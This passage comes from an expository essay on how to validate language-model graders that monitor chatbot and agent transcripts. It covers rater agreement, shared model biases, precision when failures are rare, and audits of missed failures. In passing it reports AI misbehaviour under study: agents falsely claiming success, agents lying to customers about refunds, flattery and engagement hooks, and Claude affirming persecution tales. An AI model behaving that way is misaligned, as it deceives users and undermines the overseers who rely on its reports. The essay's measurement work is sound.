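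Six clinicians took part, and three of them rated each conversation without knowing which chatbot it featured. Alpha among the clinicians was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.71 to 0.82. All three gave the same rating in 336 of 450 cases. When two clinicians disagreed, the most common combination was "best practice" from one and "high potential for harm" from the other. The rubric makes this likely because the most severe item a rater ticks decides the whole rating, so two clinicians who differ on a single item can end up at opposite ends of the scale.

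Bentley and colleagues then gave the same form to four models and compared each model's ratings with the clinicians' consensus, which was usually the rating at least two of the three had chosen. Alpha was 0.82 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.81 for GPT-4o, 0.78 for GPT-5.2 and 0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

A consensus is easier to agree with than an individual, because voting removes some individual mistakes. If four people each label 90% of pass/fail cases correctly and make their mistakes independently, any two of them will agree on 82% of cases, but any one will agree with the majority of the other three on about 88%. So GPT-4o's score of 0.81 against the clinicians' consensus doesn't show that it is more reliable than a clinician, even though the clinicians scored 0.77 with one another. A fairer comparison treats GPT-4o as one more individual rater. When the team did this, alpha for the whole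 group was 0.76, almost the same as for the clinicians alone. GPT-4o was about as consistent with the clinicians as they were with one another, which is a good result.

The graders did less well on the most serious cases. The clinicians' consensus was "high potential for harm" in 106 cases. GPT-5.2 gave the same rating in 90 of them (84.9%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 82 (77.4%), with the other two graders in between. Sonnet had the highest alpha of the four but the lowest sensitivity to serious harm. The eight-case difference could be chance, but it shows why a developer shouldn't choose a grader by alpha alone.

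Agreement also varied with the chatbot. GPT-4o's alpha with the consensus was 0.92 when GPT-4o was also the chatbot and 0.71 when the chatbot was Gemini 3. GPT-4o's conversations were probably easier to grade, rather than GPT-4o favouring its own replies, because the clinicians also agreed best about GPT-4o and the other three graders showed a similar pattern. During practice, the team had noticed that raters were less consistent about chatbots with longer, more complex replies. If ease of grading does explain the difference, a grader validated on one chatbot may do worse on its successor. Agreement was also higher when the simulated user was at imminent risk and spoke openly about it than when the signs were subtler. All these comparisons are rough, because there were only 30 conversations per chatbot.

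Each grader also rated the full set five times, and alpha between its runs ranged from 0.92 to 0.98, so repeating the run would change few verdicts. The verdicts could still be wrong, because a model that misreads a rule will probably misread it the same way each time.

An early version of the grader agreed with clinicians much less often, matching individual clinicians on only 41% to 60% of ratings, depending on the part of the rubric (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025, *VERA-MH Concept Paper*). It was also more lenient than they were, and the clinicians were inconsistent with one another. The team then revised the rubric and the grader and trained the clinicians more thoroughly, so the later gain in agreement can't be credited to the grader alone.

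Bentley and colleagues, who wrote the 2026 study, all work for Spring Health, the mental-health company that developed VERA-MH, and hold equity in it. The six clinicians work there too, and Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that coworkers with shared training and procedures may agree more than clinicians in general would. The sample also contained a far higher share of failures than real traffic does. About 24% of the consensus ratings were "high potential for harm", whereas the clinicians in the Ash study found suicidal or self-harm content of any kind in 1% of randomly chosen conversations.

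### How agreement varies with the label

An overall agreement figure can combine labels that a grader handles almost perfectly with labels it handles badly. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu et al., 2026) graded chatbot replies for nine behaviours that might foster unhealthy attachment, such as flattering the user or claiming to have a body and a home. In a first check, six people labelled 90 replies, with two people labelling each reply. Kappa was 0.71 between the main grader, Claude Opus 4.6, and the people, and 0.76 among the people themselves.

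The team then checked 20 new replies for each behaviour. For invented personal details, the kappa between Claude and people was 0.95, higher than the 0.90 between people. For flattery, it was 0.44, compared with 0.76 between people. An invented detail, such as a claim to have a body, is visible in the text, but a reader can only spot flattery by deciding how much praise the user's message deserved, which Huang and colleagues consider the hardest judgement in their rubric to automate.

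Agreement also depended on which model did the grading. For "engagement hooks", attempts to prolong a conversation beyond what the user wanted, Claude's kappa with people was 0.66 and GPT-5.4's was 0.18. Across the full benchmark, GPT-5.4 flagged this behaviour in 79.3% of the replies checked for it, and Claude in 49.3%. A published kappa therefore applies to one grader on one label, and developers who switch to another model need to measure it again.

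*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) examines what models do when a user disputes their answer. A Llama model graded 32,340 replies, one person labelled 320 of them, and a second person labelled 100 of those. The grader agreed with the first person at a kappa of 0.94 on whether a reply contained an explicit apology, and the two people agreed at 0.91. The corresponding figures were only 0.52 and 0.54 for what the model did with its original claim (kept it, softened it, dropped it or replaced it). Both the grader and the people had difficulty identifying softened claims, and both figures rose to 0.67 when the researchers merged the four options into "kept" and "dropped".

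Some kappas depend on a handful of cases. In Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, AI agents negotiated with each other over shared resources, and language models labelled what happened in each round. On 40 rounds that people had also labelled, kappa ranged from 0.30, for recovery from a misunderstanding, to 0.79, for threatening language. People had found threats in only two of those rounds, and the grader had flagged three. If the grader had missed one of the two and flagged a different round instead, the 0.79 would have been 0.36. The 0.30 has a clearer cause, which is that the grader flagged a recovery in 40% of the rounds and people found one in only 15%.

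| Label | Grader with human (kappa) | Human with human (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Invented personal details (Huang and colleagues) | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Engagement hooks (Huang and colleagues) | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Flattery (Huang and colleagues) | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Explicit apology (Alnasser and colleagues) | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| What became of the claim (Alnasser and colleagues) | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Threatening language (Yao and colleagues) | 0.79 | – |
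| Recovery from misunderstanding (Yao and colleagues) | 0.30 | – |

Labeling why something happened tends to be harder than labeling what happened. *Mind the Goal* (Piskala, Chen and colleagues, 2025) evaluated an Amazon assistant that answers employees' questions. Three language models divided each conversation into the user's goals, judged whether each reply had succeeded, and assigned each failure one of seven causes, such as misunderstanding the request or finding no relevant documents. Human reviewers agreed with the models on everything in about 75% of cases. They disagreed about the goals or the quality of replies in 13%, and about the cause of failure in 17%.

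Piskala and colleagues give only percentages, which makes these figures hard to compare. Random guessing would match far more often on a yes-or-no label than on a choice among seven causes, so 83% agreement on causes may show more skill than 87% on the other tasks. But most of the assistant's goals succeeded, and a conversation without failures has no cause to disagree about. If the 17% disagreement was measured across all conversations, the rate among the failed ones must be much higher.

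### The argument for replacing people

Results like those for VERA-MH, and Zheng and colleagues' earlier ones for GPT-4, suggest that a good grader could take over from human reviewers. The argument goes like this:

1. The best available standard for a label is the judgement of qualified people.
2. Qualified people disagree with one another, so no rater can match all of them.
3. The grader agrees with people as often as they agree with one another.
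4. Therefore, replacing a person with the grader makes the labels no worse.

The argument is strong, because it would be unfair to demand that a grader match one psychologist perfectly when a second psychologist would not. It works best where labels are most subjective, since no fact can settle a disagreement. The shop, however, has an action log that shows whether a refund went through. Two reviewers who never open the log may agree with each other and with the grader when all three are wrong about the refund.

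Two raters can disagree with a third equally often but about completely different transcripts. In Alnasser and colleagues' study, kappas of 0.52 and 0.54 on what became of the claim make the grader look as good as a second human. But the two people chose the same option for 69 of the 100 replies they both labelled, and the grader matched them on only 44.9% of those. The people disagreed mostly about replies that were hard to classify, while the grader often mislabelled replies that both people found clear. Merging the options into broader ones raised the match to 85.2%, so most of the grader's mistakes were about how far the claim had changed. Anyone who needs that finer distinction would still lose a lot by replacing either person with this grader.

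In *EUDAIMONIA*, the three model graders agreed with one another about flattery more than they agreed with people. Their kappas with one another ranged from 0.68 to 0.82, while their kappas with people ranged from 0.33 to 0.44. The comparison isn't exact, because people checked only 20 replies and the graders' agreement with one another was measured on many more. Still, it suggests that the graders apply a similar standard for flattery, which differs from people's. A second human reviewer would have a fair chance of noticing the resulting mistakes, but a second model probably wouldn't, and a single grader would repeat them across every transcript it reads.

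An average over several kinds of error can also hide a serious weakness. GPT-4o rated the VERA-MH conversations more harshly than the clinicians' consensus in 25 cases and more leniently in 25, but the direction of its errors differed between parts of the rubric. On respecting the limits of an AI, which covers diagnosing the user or giving information about suicide methods, the clinicians chose "high potential for harm" in 37 of 270 individual ratings (13.7%), while GPT-4o did so in 3 of 90 (3.3%). GPT-4o was stricter than the clinicians about guiding users to human help, so the totals came out nearly equal. A company that replaced its clinicians with GPT-4o would find roughly the right number of serious failures but overlook many chatbots that diagnose their users.

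Small samples make even the third step hard to establish. With 90 replies, the human kappa of 0.76 in *EUDAIMONIA* has a 95% confidence interval of very roughly 0.62 to 0.90. A gap of 0.05 between grader and people is therefore compatible with the grader being somewhat better than a person or clearly worse. The grader's kappa with individual annotators ranged from 0.43 to 0.86, so a study with a single annotator could have reported a value as low as 0.43 or as high as 0.86.

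The problem is worse when failures are rare, because a grader can miss many of them with little effect on overall agreement. If the shop's grader caught 45% of failures instead of 90%, its agreement with a perfect reader would drop only from 97.96% to 97.74%. Nobody would notice the difference in a random sample of a few hundred transcripts, which would contain only one or two failures. Agreement statistics also give every transcript the same weight, although missing one conversation in which a chatbot encourages suicide is much worse than misjudging several clumsy replies.

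The argument is more persuasive when the labels are used only to compare systems. Huang and colleagues had three graders from different companies score 26 chatbots, plus three variants of one of them. The graders differed on absolute failure rates, sometimes by more than ten percentage points, yet ranked the chatbots in almost the same order. Someone could reasonably rely on any of the three to choose between chatbots, but not to learn how often a chatbot fails. Even the comparison would be unreliable if the graders shared a bias that favours some chatbots over others.

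### The alternative annotator test

In 2025, Calderon, Reichart and Dror turned the replacement argument into a statistical procedure called the alternative annotator test. It needs at least three people who have labelled the same items. The researcher sets one person aside and checks, item by item, whether that person or the grader better matches the remaining people's labels, and a tie counts for both. The grader beats the person if it does at least as well on enough items, after a small allowance because the grader is cheaper and faster. The researcher repeats this for each person, using a significance test each time, and the grader passes if it beats at least half of them.

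This method is clearly better than comparing two kappas. It compares the person and the grader with the same annotators, so the grader gains no unfair advantage from being compared with a consensus. Researchers must also state how much accuracy they would give up to save money, because they have to set the allowance. The significance test makes it harder for a grader to pass by luck on a tiny sample.

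But the test still averages over items, so a sample with few failures makes it easy to pass. If the shop's developers drew 100 transcripts at random, there would be a 61% chance that none contained a failure. A grader that never flags anything would then tie with careful human readers on every transcript and pass. One failure in the sample would make little difference, because the grader would lose on that transcript and tie on the other 99. The developers could avoid this by collecting enough real failures and running the test on them separately.

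### When models agree with one another

Some developers use the majority verdict of several models instead of human labels. This can work if the models make different mistakes. Suppose three graders each miss 10% of the shop's 500 failures. If their misses are independent, a majority vote misses only about 14 failures. If they all miss the same 50, the vote misses those 50 too, and the graders' perfect agreement makes the result look more trustworthy than it is.

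*Agreement Is Not Validity* (Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues, 2026) tested this on transcripts of human tutors teaching schoolchildren mathematics online. The task was to decide why a student had given a wrong answer. The codebook offered five reasons, including a conceptual gap (the student has a wrong mathematical idea) and a procedural slip (the student uses the right method but makes an error carrying it out). A sixth label was for cases without enough evidence to tell.

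Two researchers independently labelled 100 excerpts, agreeing with a kappa of 0.588. They then settled the 29 disputed cases without seeing any model's answer. Three models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5) labelled the same excerpts, each with the full codebook and 17 worked examples. Their kappas ranged from 0.524 to 0.597 with the human labels and from 0.755 to 0.781 with one another.

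A majority vote of the three models reached an agreement of 0.568 with the human labels, no better than the best single model. A newer Gemini model with the maximum amount of reasoning reached 0.594. Neither more models nor more reasoning helped much, because the models shared the same biases. Whatever the true reason for a wrong answer, their most common mistake was to label it a conceptual gap. They also used the "not enough evidence" category too rarely. Each model put only 9 or 10 of the 100 excerpts there, compared with 21 in the human labels. In one excerpt, a student got two steps of a division right before the recording became unclear, and all three models diagnosed a conceptual gap.

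The two researchers agreed only moderately at first, so the models may have been right and the researchers wrong about some excerpts. Cohn and colleagues also accept that their labels are open to question, and suggest that some excerpts may fit more than one. But it is hard to argue that the models were right about the unclear recording, where the student's final answer is missing. The study is small, and the researchers deliberately included many difficult cases, so it can't show how often models share a bias in other kinds of conversation.

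All three models would have passed under the replacement argument, because their agreement with the human labels was close to the agreement between the two people. Yet a tutoring company that used them would tell many children who had only slipped up that they didn't understand the mathematics.

The system in *Mind the Goal* has the same risk. It accepts a label as correct when at least two of its three models agree, and sends the case to a person only when all three differ. Whether a reply succeeded has only two possible answers, so three models can't all differ on it, and the rule as described would never send that question to a person, even if the models were wrong. Comparing the models' labels helps find transcripts where those labels are uncertain, but only independent human labels can show whether the models are right when they agree.

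### Setting an acceptance rule in advance

Deciding beforehand what a grader must achieve is safer, because a team that sees the results first can nearly always find a reason to call them good enough. Cohn and colleagues chose a kappa of 0.70 as their benchmark in advance, treating it as a guide to interpretation rather than a universal standard. None of their models reached it. Bentley and colleagues used an alpha of 0.70 as their threshold for reliable agreement, and all four of their graders met it.

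A rule can also cover the quality of individual flags. Suppose the shop's developers accept a grader only if its kappa is at least 0.70 and reviewers reject no more than 15% of its flags. They also need to specify the sample, because the shop's grader passes on the balanced test set, with a kappa of 0.88 and 10 of 460 flags rejected (2.2%), but fails on real traffic, with a kappa of 0.30 and 1,990 of 2,440 flags rejected (81.6%).

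Developers sometimes call the share of flags that reviewers reject a "false-positive rate", but the term usually means the share of good transcripts that the grader flags. In the shop's case, that share is 2% in both samples. A 15% limit would be very strict for rejected flags and very lax for flagged good transcripts, so developers should specify which share the limit applies to.

This rule also doesn't directly test for missed failures. A grader that flagged 275 of the shop's 500 failures and nothing else would pass, with a kappa of 0.71 and no rejected flags, despite missing 45% of the failures. The rule therefore also needs a minimum sensitivity, and the sample needs enough real failures to measure it.

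Some checks apply to each flag instead of to the grader as a whole. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests whether customer-service agents lie about what customers are owed. Its grader has to quote the false statement, and a program discards the flag if the quotation doesn't match a line the agent wrote. The shop could easily do the same. This would remove flags based on invented quotations, but a reviewer would still have to check whether the quoted statements were false.

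## False alarms and missed failures when failures are rare

The shop's grader looks excellent on a balanced test set and poor on real traffic because failures are much rarer in real traffic. When failures are rare, false alarms fill the review queue, and the failures the grader misses are hidden among a huge number of good transcripts. Teams usually notice the false alarms first because someone has to read them.

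### How precision falls as failures become rarer

Out of all transcripts, the grader correctly flags a share equal to sensitivity × prevalence, and wrongly flags a share equal to (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence). Precision is the correct flags divided by all the flags:

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose the shop leaves its grader alone, with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, and only the assistant's failure rate changes. For every 100,000 transcripts, the reviewers would receive these flags:

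| Prevalence | Real failures flagged | Good transcripts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,500 | 1,900 | 70.3% |
| 0.5% | 450 | 1,990 | 18.4% |
| 0.05% | 45 | 1,999 | 2.2% |

The number of real failures falls tenfold from each row to the next, but the number of false alarms barely changes because nearly all the transcripts are good in every row. Precision therefore falls as the product improves. If the shop's engineers fixed nine-tenths of the false claims, precision would fall from 18% to 2%, and reviewers might think the grader had broken.

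When failures are very rare, precision is roughly the prevalence multiplied by the ratio of sensitivity to the false positive rate. The shop's grader flags 90% of bad transcripts and 2% of good ones, so its precision is about 45 times the prevalence. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) derives the same approximation and warns that large numbers of false alarms can make people ignore the real ones.

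Developers can also use the formula to decide which error to work on. If the grader caught all 500 failures, precision would rise only from 18.4% to 20.1%. Halving the false positive rate to 1% would raise precision to 31.1%. For half the flags to be right, the false positive rate must fall to about 0.45%, which is the share of all transcripts that the grader correctly flags as failures.

Showing that a false positive rate is that low takes many good transcripts. Suppose the shop tests its grader on 100 good transcripts and the grader flags none of them. The measured precision is then 100% at any prevalence. But a grader with a false positive rate of 3% would pass the same test about one time in twenty, and its precision on the shop's traffic would be only 13%. *SITO* (2026) tests a commercial moderation service in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk (a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian). To account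 for this uncertainty, it calculates precision from the pessimistic end of each confidence interval, at assumed prevalences of 1%, 5% and 10%.

### OpenAI's estimates for sensitive conversations

Some of the failures that worry developers most are far rarer than the shop's. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated how often ChatGPT users show signs of three kinds of distress.

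| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

These are rates of distress among users, and ChatGPT may have responded well. The suicide figure for users counts explicit signs of planning or intent, while the one for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

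A grader as accurate as the shop's, run on a million messages to look for psychosis or mania, would catch 90 of the 100 real cases and raise almost 20,000 false alarms. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall. It compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. But it gives no error rates for its own detectors and doesn't say whether it adjusted its estimates for false alarms. Bentley and colleagues, who conducted the VERA-MH study, cite OpenAI's suicide estimate as roughly 1.2 million people a week. If half of those were false alarms, the true number would be 600,000.

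OpenAI also had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 of its models' responses to serious mental-health situations. The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. That would be a kappa of about 0.42 to 0.54 if they had called half the responses undesirable. Reviewers' mistakes matter more when most flags are false. Suppose the shop's reviewers confirm all 450 real failures but also wrongly confirm 5% of the 1,990 false alarms. About 100 good transcripts would then be counted as failures, making up nearly one in five of the confirmed cases.

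On more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, OpenAI's automated graders judged the updated GPT-5 compliant with the company's guidelines 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that OpenAI built the tests around cases where existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, and that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The 27% figure therefore doesn't mean that ChatGPT had been mishandling 73% of conversations with people in a mental-health crisis.

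Choosing hard cases gives developers enough failures to measure progress, but it also favours the new model. If testers collect conversations that the old model handled badly, a new model that is no better overall but makes different mistakes will score higher on them. In the mental-health test, failures fell by 89% (from 73% to 8%), while OpenAI estimates a 65% fall in real traffic. For emotional reliance, failures fell by 94% in the test and about 80% in traffic. The selection of cases may explain part of these gaps, but not all of them, because the figures for suicide and self-harm were close (61% in the test and 65% in traffic). OpenAI doesn't give the starting failure rates for real traffic, so we can't tell how often ChatGPT still responds badly.

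### How MagicSchool cut its false alarms

MagicSchool, whose AI products for schools handle millions of messages a month, had so many false alarms that its analysts could no longer use the review queue properly. The company runs 21 graders, each looking for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a student's distress or cutting an answer off halfway. Over six months, the graders flagged 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations. Rohlfs and colleagues had a second model re-examine every flag, and it failed to corroborate 94% of them. Once, a vendor's upgrade to a grader's model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, and staff had to spend time confirming that the product itself had not got worse.

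The second model could also be wrong, so 94% is not a measured rate of false alarms. It did not reread the evaluations that passed, so it could only remove flags.

The team then changed three things.

- It ran most graders several times on each case, up to five, and raised a flag only if every run failed the case. Split verdicts went into a separate record instead of the main queue.
- It chose a model for each grader. Claude Sonnet 4.5 suited judgements about tone and teaching, and GPT-5.4 suited checks of mathematics and structure.
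- It narrowed the rubrics. Some now fail a reply only when the violation is unambiguous, some only when it dominates the reply, and some judge the reply as a whole instead of failing it for any one item on a checklist.

The sycophancy rubric shows why the last change can matter. One of its old rules failed any reply with at least three phrases of excessive praise close together, including warm replies that also corrected the student's work. The new rule fails a reply only if it has at least five such phrases and they are obvious on a first reading and visibly crowd out the teaching.

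The team compared the old and new graders on 2,482 synthetic cases, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered prompts designed to be risky. The old graders raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 were real failures, a precision of 0.6%. The new graders raised 88 flags, of which 43 were real failures, raising precision to 48.9%.

The new precision is close to half because the flags are now split almost evenly between false alarms and confirmed failures. Twenty-one graders each gave a verdict on 2,482 cases, for 52,122 verdicts in total. False alarms fell from 7.6% of those verdicts to 0.09%, and confirmed failures made up 0.08%.

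The improvement is probably real, since a queue of 88 flags is more useful than one of 4,002, but its size is less certain. The team checked the old flags with a mixture of fixed rules and human reading, but read all the new ones by hand. Confirmed failures rose from 24 to 43 even though the number of flags fell by 98%, so either the new graders found failures that the old ones missed, or the fixed rules had thrown out some real ones. The team also tuned the new graders on the same 2,482 cases and held back no separate test set, so the graders may do worse on new cases. And 30 of the 43 confirmed flags were for malformed or cut-off replies, so we can learn little from the results about how precise the graders are for student safety.

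Some of the gain also comes from counting fewer things as failures. If a rubric requires flattery to dominate a reply, a reply with only one gushing paragraph now passes. That makes sense if MagicSchool would never change its product because of one gushing paragraph, but then failure rates from before and after the rubric change can't be compared.

The team's evidence about missed failures is weaker. It wrote 570 deliberately severe failures, and the new graders caught them all. But the team had dropped borderline cases, and for most categories it kept a case only if several language models also recognized the failure. For the most critical graders, it had also rejected any version that missed a case. These choices made a perfect score more likely. Some graders had as few as 12 of these cases, and catching 12 out of 12 is compatible with a true sensitivity of 73.5%. Rohlfs and colleagues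 say their test doesn't measure sensitivity to moderate failures, and nobody labelled all the benchmark cases that the graders passed.

### What repeated runs and panels can fix

A unanimous panel helps less when its members make the same mistakes. Suppose the shop runs its grader three times on each transcript and flags only those that fail all three times. If the runs make their mistakes independently, all three will flag a real failure 72.9% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) and a good transcript 0.0008% of the time (0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02). The shop would find about 365 of its 500 failures, with about one false alarm. If the runs always make the same mistakes, the shop would get the same 2,440 flags as from a single run, at three times the cost.

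Repeated runs seem much closer to identical than to independent. In the VERA-MH study, each model's ratings barely changed over five runs. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured the correlation between mistakes directly, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. On a set of comparisons designed to trick judges, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for repeated runs of the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. Combining five votes from the smallest Qwen3 model gave the right answer 48.2% of the time, compared with 46.3% for one vote.

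Other studies have found less consistency. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges changed about 14% of their verdicts when they compared the same two answers again. The verdict never changed for many questions, but it was nearly random for a few. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), even the most consistent judge gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of cases from MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' benchmark. Verdicts probably vary more when a judge chooses between two similar answers than when it looks for a false claim about a refund. Still, these results suggest that some transcripts get nearly random verdicts, and requiring a panel to be unanimous is a good way to remove the resulting flags.

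Yang and colleagues predict a panel's accuracy with a model in which each item has its own chance of being misjudged. Its predictions were within two percentage points of what they observed. Applying it to the shop, with the same correlation for false alarms and misses, gives a sense of what three unanimous runs would do:

| Correlation between mistakes | Real failures flagged | False alarms | Precision |
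|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 365 | 1 | 99.8% |
| 0.70 | 429 | 1,162 | 27.0% |
| 0.95 | 447 | 1,845 | 19.5% |
| 1 (identical) | 450 | 1,990 | 18.4% |

At a correlation of 0.70, the panel removes 42% of the false alarms. Rohlfs and colleagues saw a very similar drop in flags, about 40% on average, when they went from one run to three on three of their critical graders without changing the rubrics. But they credit most of their overall gain in precision to the rubrics. One grader, which checks whether the language suits a student's grade, went from flagging 11.28% of the benchmark to none of it while still using a single run.

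Using different models should help more, because their mistakes overlap less. But they still overlap a lot. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' mistakes was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

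effective votes = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

With a correlation of 0.39, nine judges are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise the total above about 2.6. All nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones.

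People disagree about many of the sentences in Kohli's study, so models may share fewer mistakes on clearer failures. MagicSchool's experience also suggests this, since a second model rejected 94% of its flags, far more than the 40% that repeated runs removed. But the second model may simply have been more lenient. Rohlfs and colleagues considered panels of different models but decided the extra complexity wasn't worth it.

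### Why missed failures are harder to see

Reviewers who read only flagged conversations can measure precision but not sensitivity, because they never see the failures the grader missed. If the shop's grader caught 45% of failures instead of 90%, reviewers would confirm 225 failures instead of 450, and precision would be 10% instead of 18%. Since they don't know the true number of failures, they could easily conclude that the assistant had improved.

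*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies the shop's problem, AI agents that report success when they have failed. If reviewers can read 10% of the transcripts, using the best language-model judge to choose them finds only 13% of the false successes (95% confidence interval 8% to 17%). Choosing transcripts at random would find 10%. A small conventional classifier that used the structure of the agent's run found 72%, but half of its flags were false alarms.

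Each further stage in a pipeline can lose more failures. The share of failures the whole pipeline catches is the product of the shares each stage keeps, with each share measured on the failures that reached that stage. If the shop put a cheap screen in front of its grader, and the screen kept 90% of the failures and the grader caught 90% of those, the two together would catch 81%, or 405 of 500. If reviewers then wrongly rejected 5% of the real failures they read, about 385 would remain. Each stage would keep at least 90% of the failures that reached it, but the pipeline would lose nearly a quarter of them overall.

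Anthropic's study of how Claude might distort its users' beliefs, values or actions shows how hard it is to measure even one of these shares. A small screening model passed 110,233 of about 1.5 million conversations, or 7.35%, to a larger model for rating. To check the screen, Sharma and colleagues ran both models on 5,000 conversations for which users had given feedback. The screen dropped 12.07% of the conversations in which the larger model found anything moderate or severe, which is the basis for the claim that it kept almost 90%.

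The 88% sensitivity estimate relies on the larger model's judgments about which conversations the screen should have kept, so it doesn't account for failures that both models missed. If the two models tend to miss the same failures, the screen's true sensitivity is lower than 88%. Conversations with feedback also differ from ordinary ones. The screen kept 21.6% of them, about three times the share it kept in the main sample, so it may miss a different proportion of failures in each group.

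### When false alarms could explain the whole result

The study's best-known figure is the 0.076% of conversations, about 1,140, rated as having severe potential for reality distortion. Even a pipeline with 99.924% specificity would produce this figure if no such conversations existed, because it would wrongly give the rating to 0.076% of harmless ones.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows why false alarms matter so much more than misses here. The relative error in a raw flag rate is

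false positive rate / prevalence − (miss rate + false positive rate)

For the shop, this is 0.02 / 0.005 − (0.10 + 0.02), or 3.88, which is why its raw flag rate is almost five times the true rate. False alarms account for almost all of the excess, and the 10% of failures that the grader misses barely reduce it. Developers can correct a reported rate if they know the grader's error rates well enough, but they seldom know them that well when failures are very rare.

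Sharma and colleagues validated their grader against one person's ratings of 50 conversations on seven measures. The two matched exactly on only 74% of the 350 ratings. The researchers deliberately included many severe cases, which helps show whether the grader recognizes them. But even if all 50 conversations had been harmless and the grader had rated none severe, its false positive rate could still have been as high as about 6%.

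Showing directly that the pipeline's false positive rate is below 0.076% would take about 4,000 harmless conversations, none of them rated "severe". The screen reduces the number needed because it removes over 92% of conversations. The main grader would have to wrongly rate about 1% of the rest as severe for the pipeline's false positive rate to reach 0.076%. About 290 harmless conversations that had passed the screen, all rated correctly, would be enough to rule out that error rate.

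Sharma and colleagues tested their classifiers of actual harm on only a handful of examples, but they argue that a grader prone to false positives would have produced many spurious detections. This is a good argument that the false positive rate is low, since a grader that flags 0.048% of conversations can't have a false positive rate much higher than 0.048%. But it doesn't establish the grader's precision, because when real cases are just as rare, most of the flags could still be wrong.

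The 1,140 conversations were probably not all harmless. The study's summaries of severe cases describe Claude confirming elaborate tales of persecution, which is hard to confuse with routine help, though a model wrote those summaries too. A more likely mistake is rating a moderate case as severe. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* reports that experts reviewing false positives in its domain usually find borderline material and rarely anything entirely benign. If the same is true here, the 0.076% figure is better evidence that such conversations occur than of how often they are severe.

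### Auditing the transcripts that passed

The obvious way to look for missed failures is to read a random sample of the transcripts that the grader passed. Lawyers have long done a similar check when they use software to find relevant documents for a court case. They call the fraction of unread documents that are relevant "elusion".

Suppose the shop's reviewers read 1,000 of the 97,560 transcripts the grader passed, which takes 50 hours at three minutes each. The chance of finding none of the 50 missed failures is (1 − 50/97,560)^1,000, or about 60%. The shop might take finding none as proof that its grader misses nothing.

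When a random sample of n items contains no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Here, that is 0.3% of the passed transcripts, or about 290 missed failures. If the grader caught 450 failures and missed 290, its sensitivity would be 61%. So an audit that finds no failures can't distinguish a grader that catches 90% of failures from one that catches 61%.

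Settling the question takes far more reading. To show that the grader catches at least 80% of failures, the reviewers would need to read about 2,600 passed transcripts and find no failures. If there were 50 missed failures among all the passed transcripts, this would happen only about a quarter of the time. Otherwise the reviewers would find a failure or two and need a still larger sample.

Legal reviewers had the same difficulty. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, the number needed to estimate elusion to within two percentage points. For the shop, two percentage points of the passed transcripts is about 1,950 transcripts, nearly four times the total number of failures. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) argues that samples of 385 or even 2,400 give only a coarse estimate of recall, which may reveal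 a major failure of the review but can't guarantee that the review succeeded.

Even an accurate audit can mislead people if it reports the wrong ratio. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) describes a case where 1% of all items are relevant and an audit certifies that the missed ones make up no more than 0.5% of all items. This guarantees only that the search found at least half of the relevant items. The shop could truthfully say that 99.9% of its passed transcripts are free of failures whether its grader caught 90% of the failures or 85%, and it could still say 99.5% if the grader caught none.

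### Testing with planted failures

Developers who have too few failures to measure sensitivity can create their own. In *SafetyScan*, Suffoletto and Preiksaitis (2025) tested a language-model scanner on conversations in which an AI counselled young adults about hazardous drinking. They copied 37 transcripts that human raters had found free of problems and inserted one concerning statement into each copy. Some statements came from the client, such as a mention of suicidal thoughts, and others came from the AI counsellor, such as a discriminatory remark or an invented detail about the client's past.

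The scanner caught 34 of the 37 planted statements and passed all 37 clean transcripts. It missed two inappropriate comments by the counsellor and one unsupported treatment recommendation. A reviewer would have to read about 7,400 random transcripts from the shop to find 37 failures, so the method saves a lot of work.

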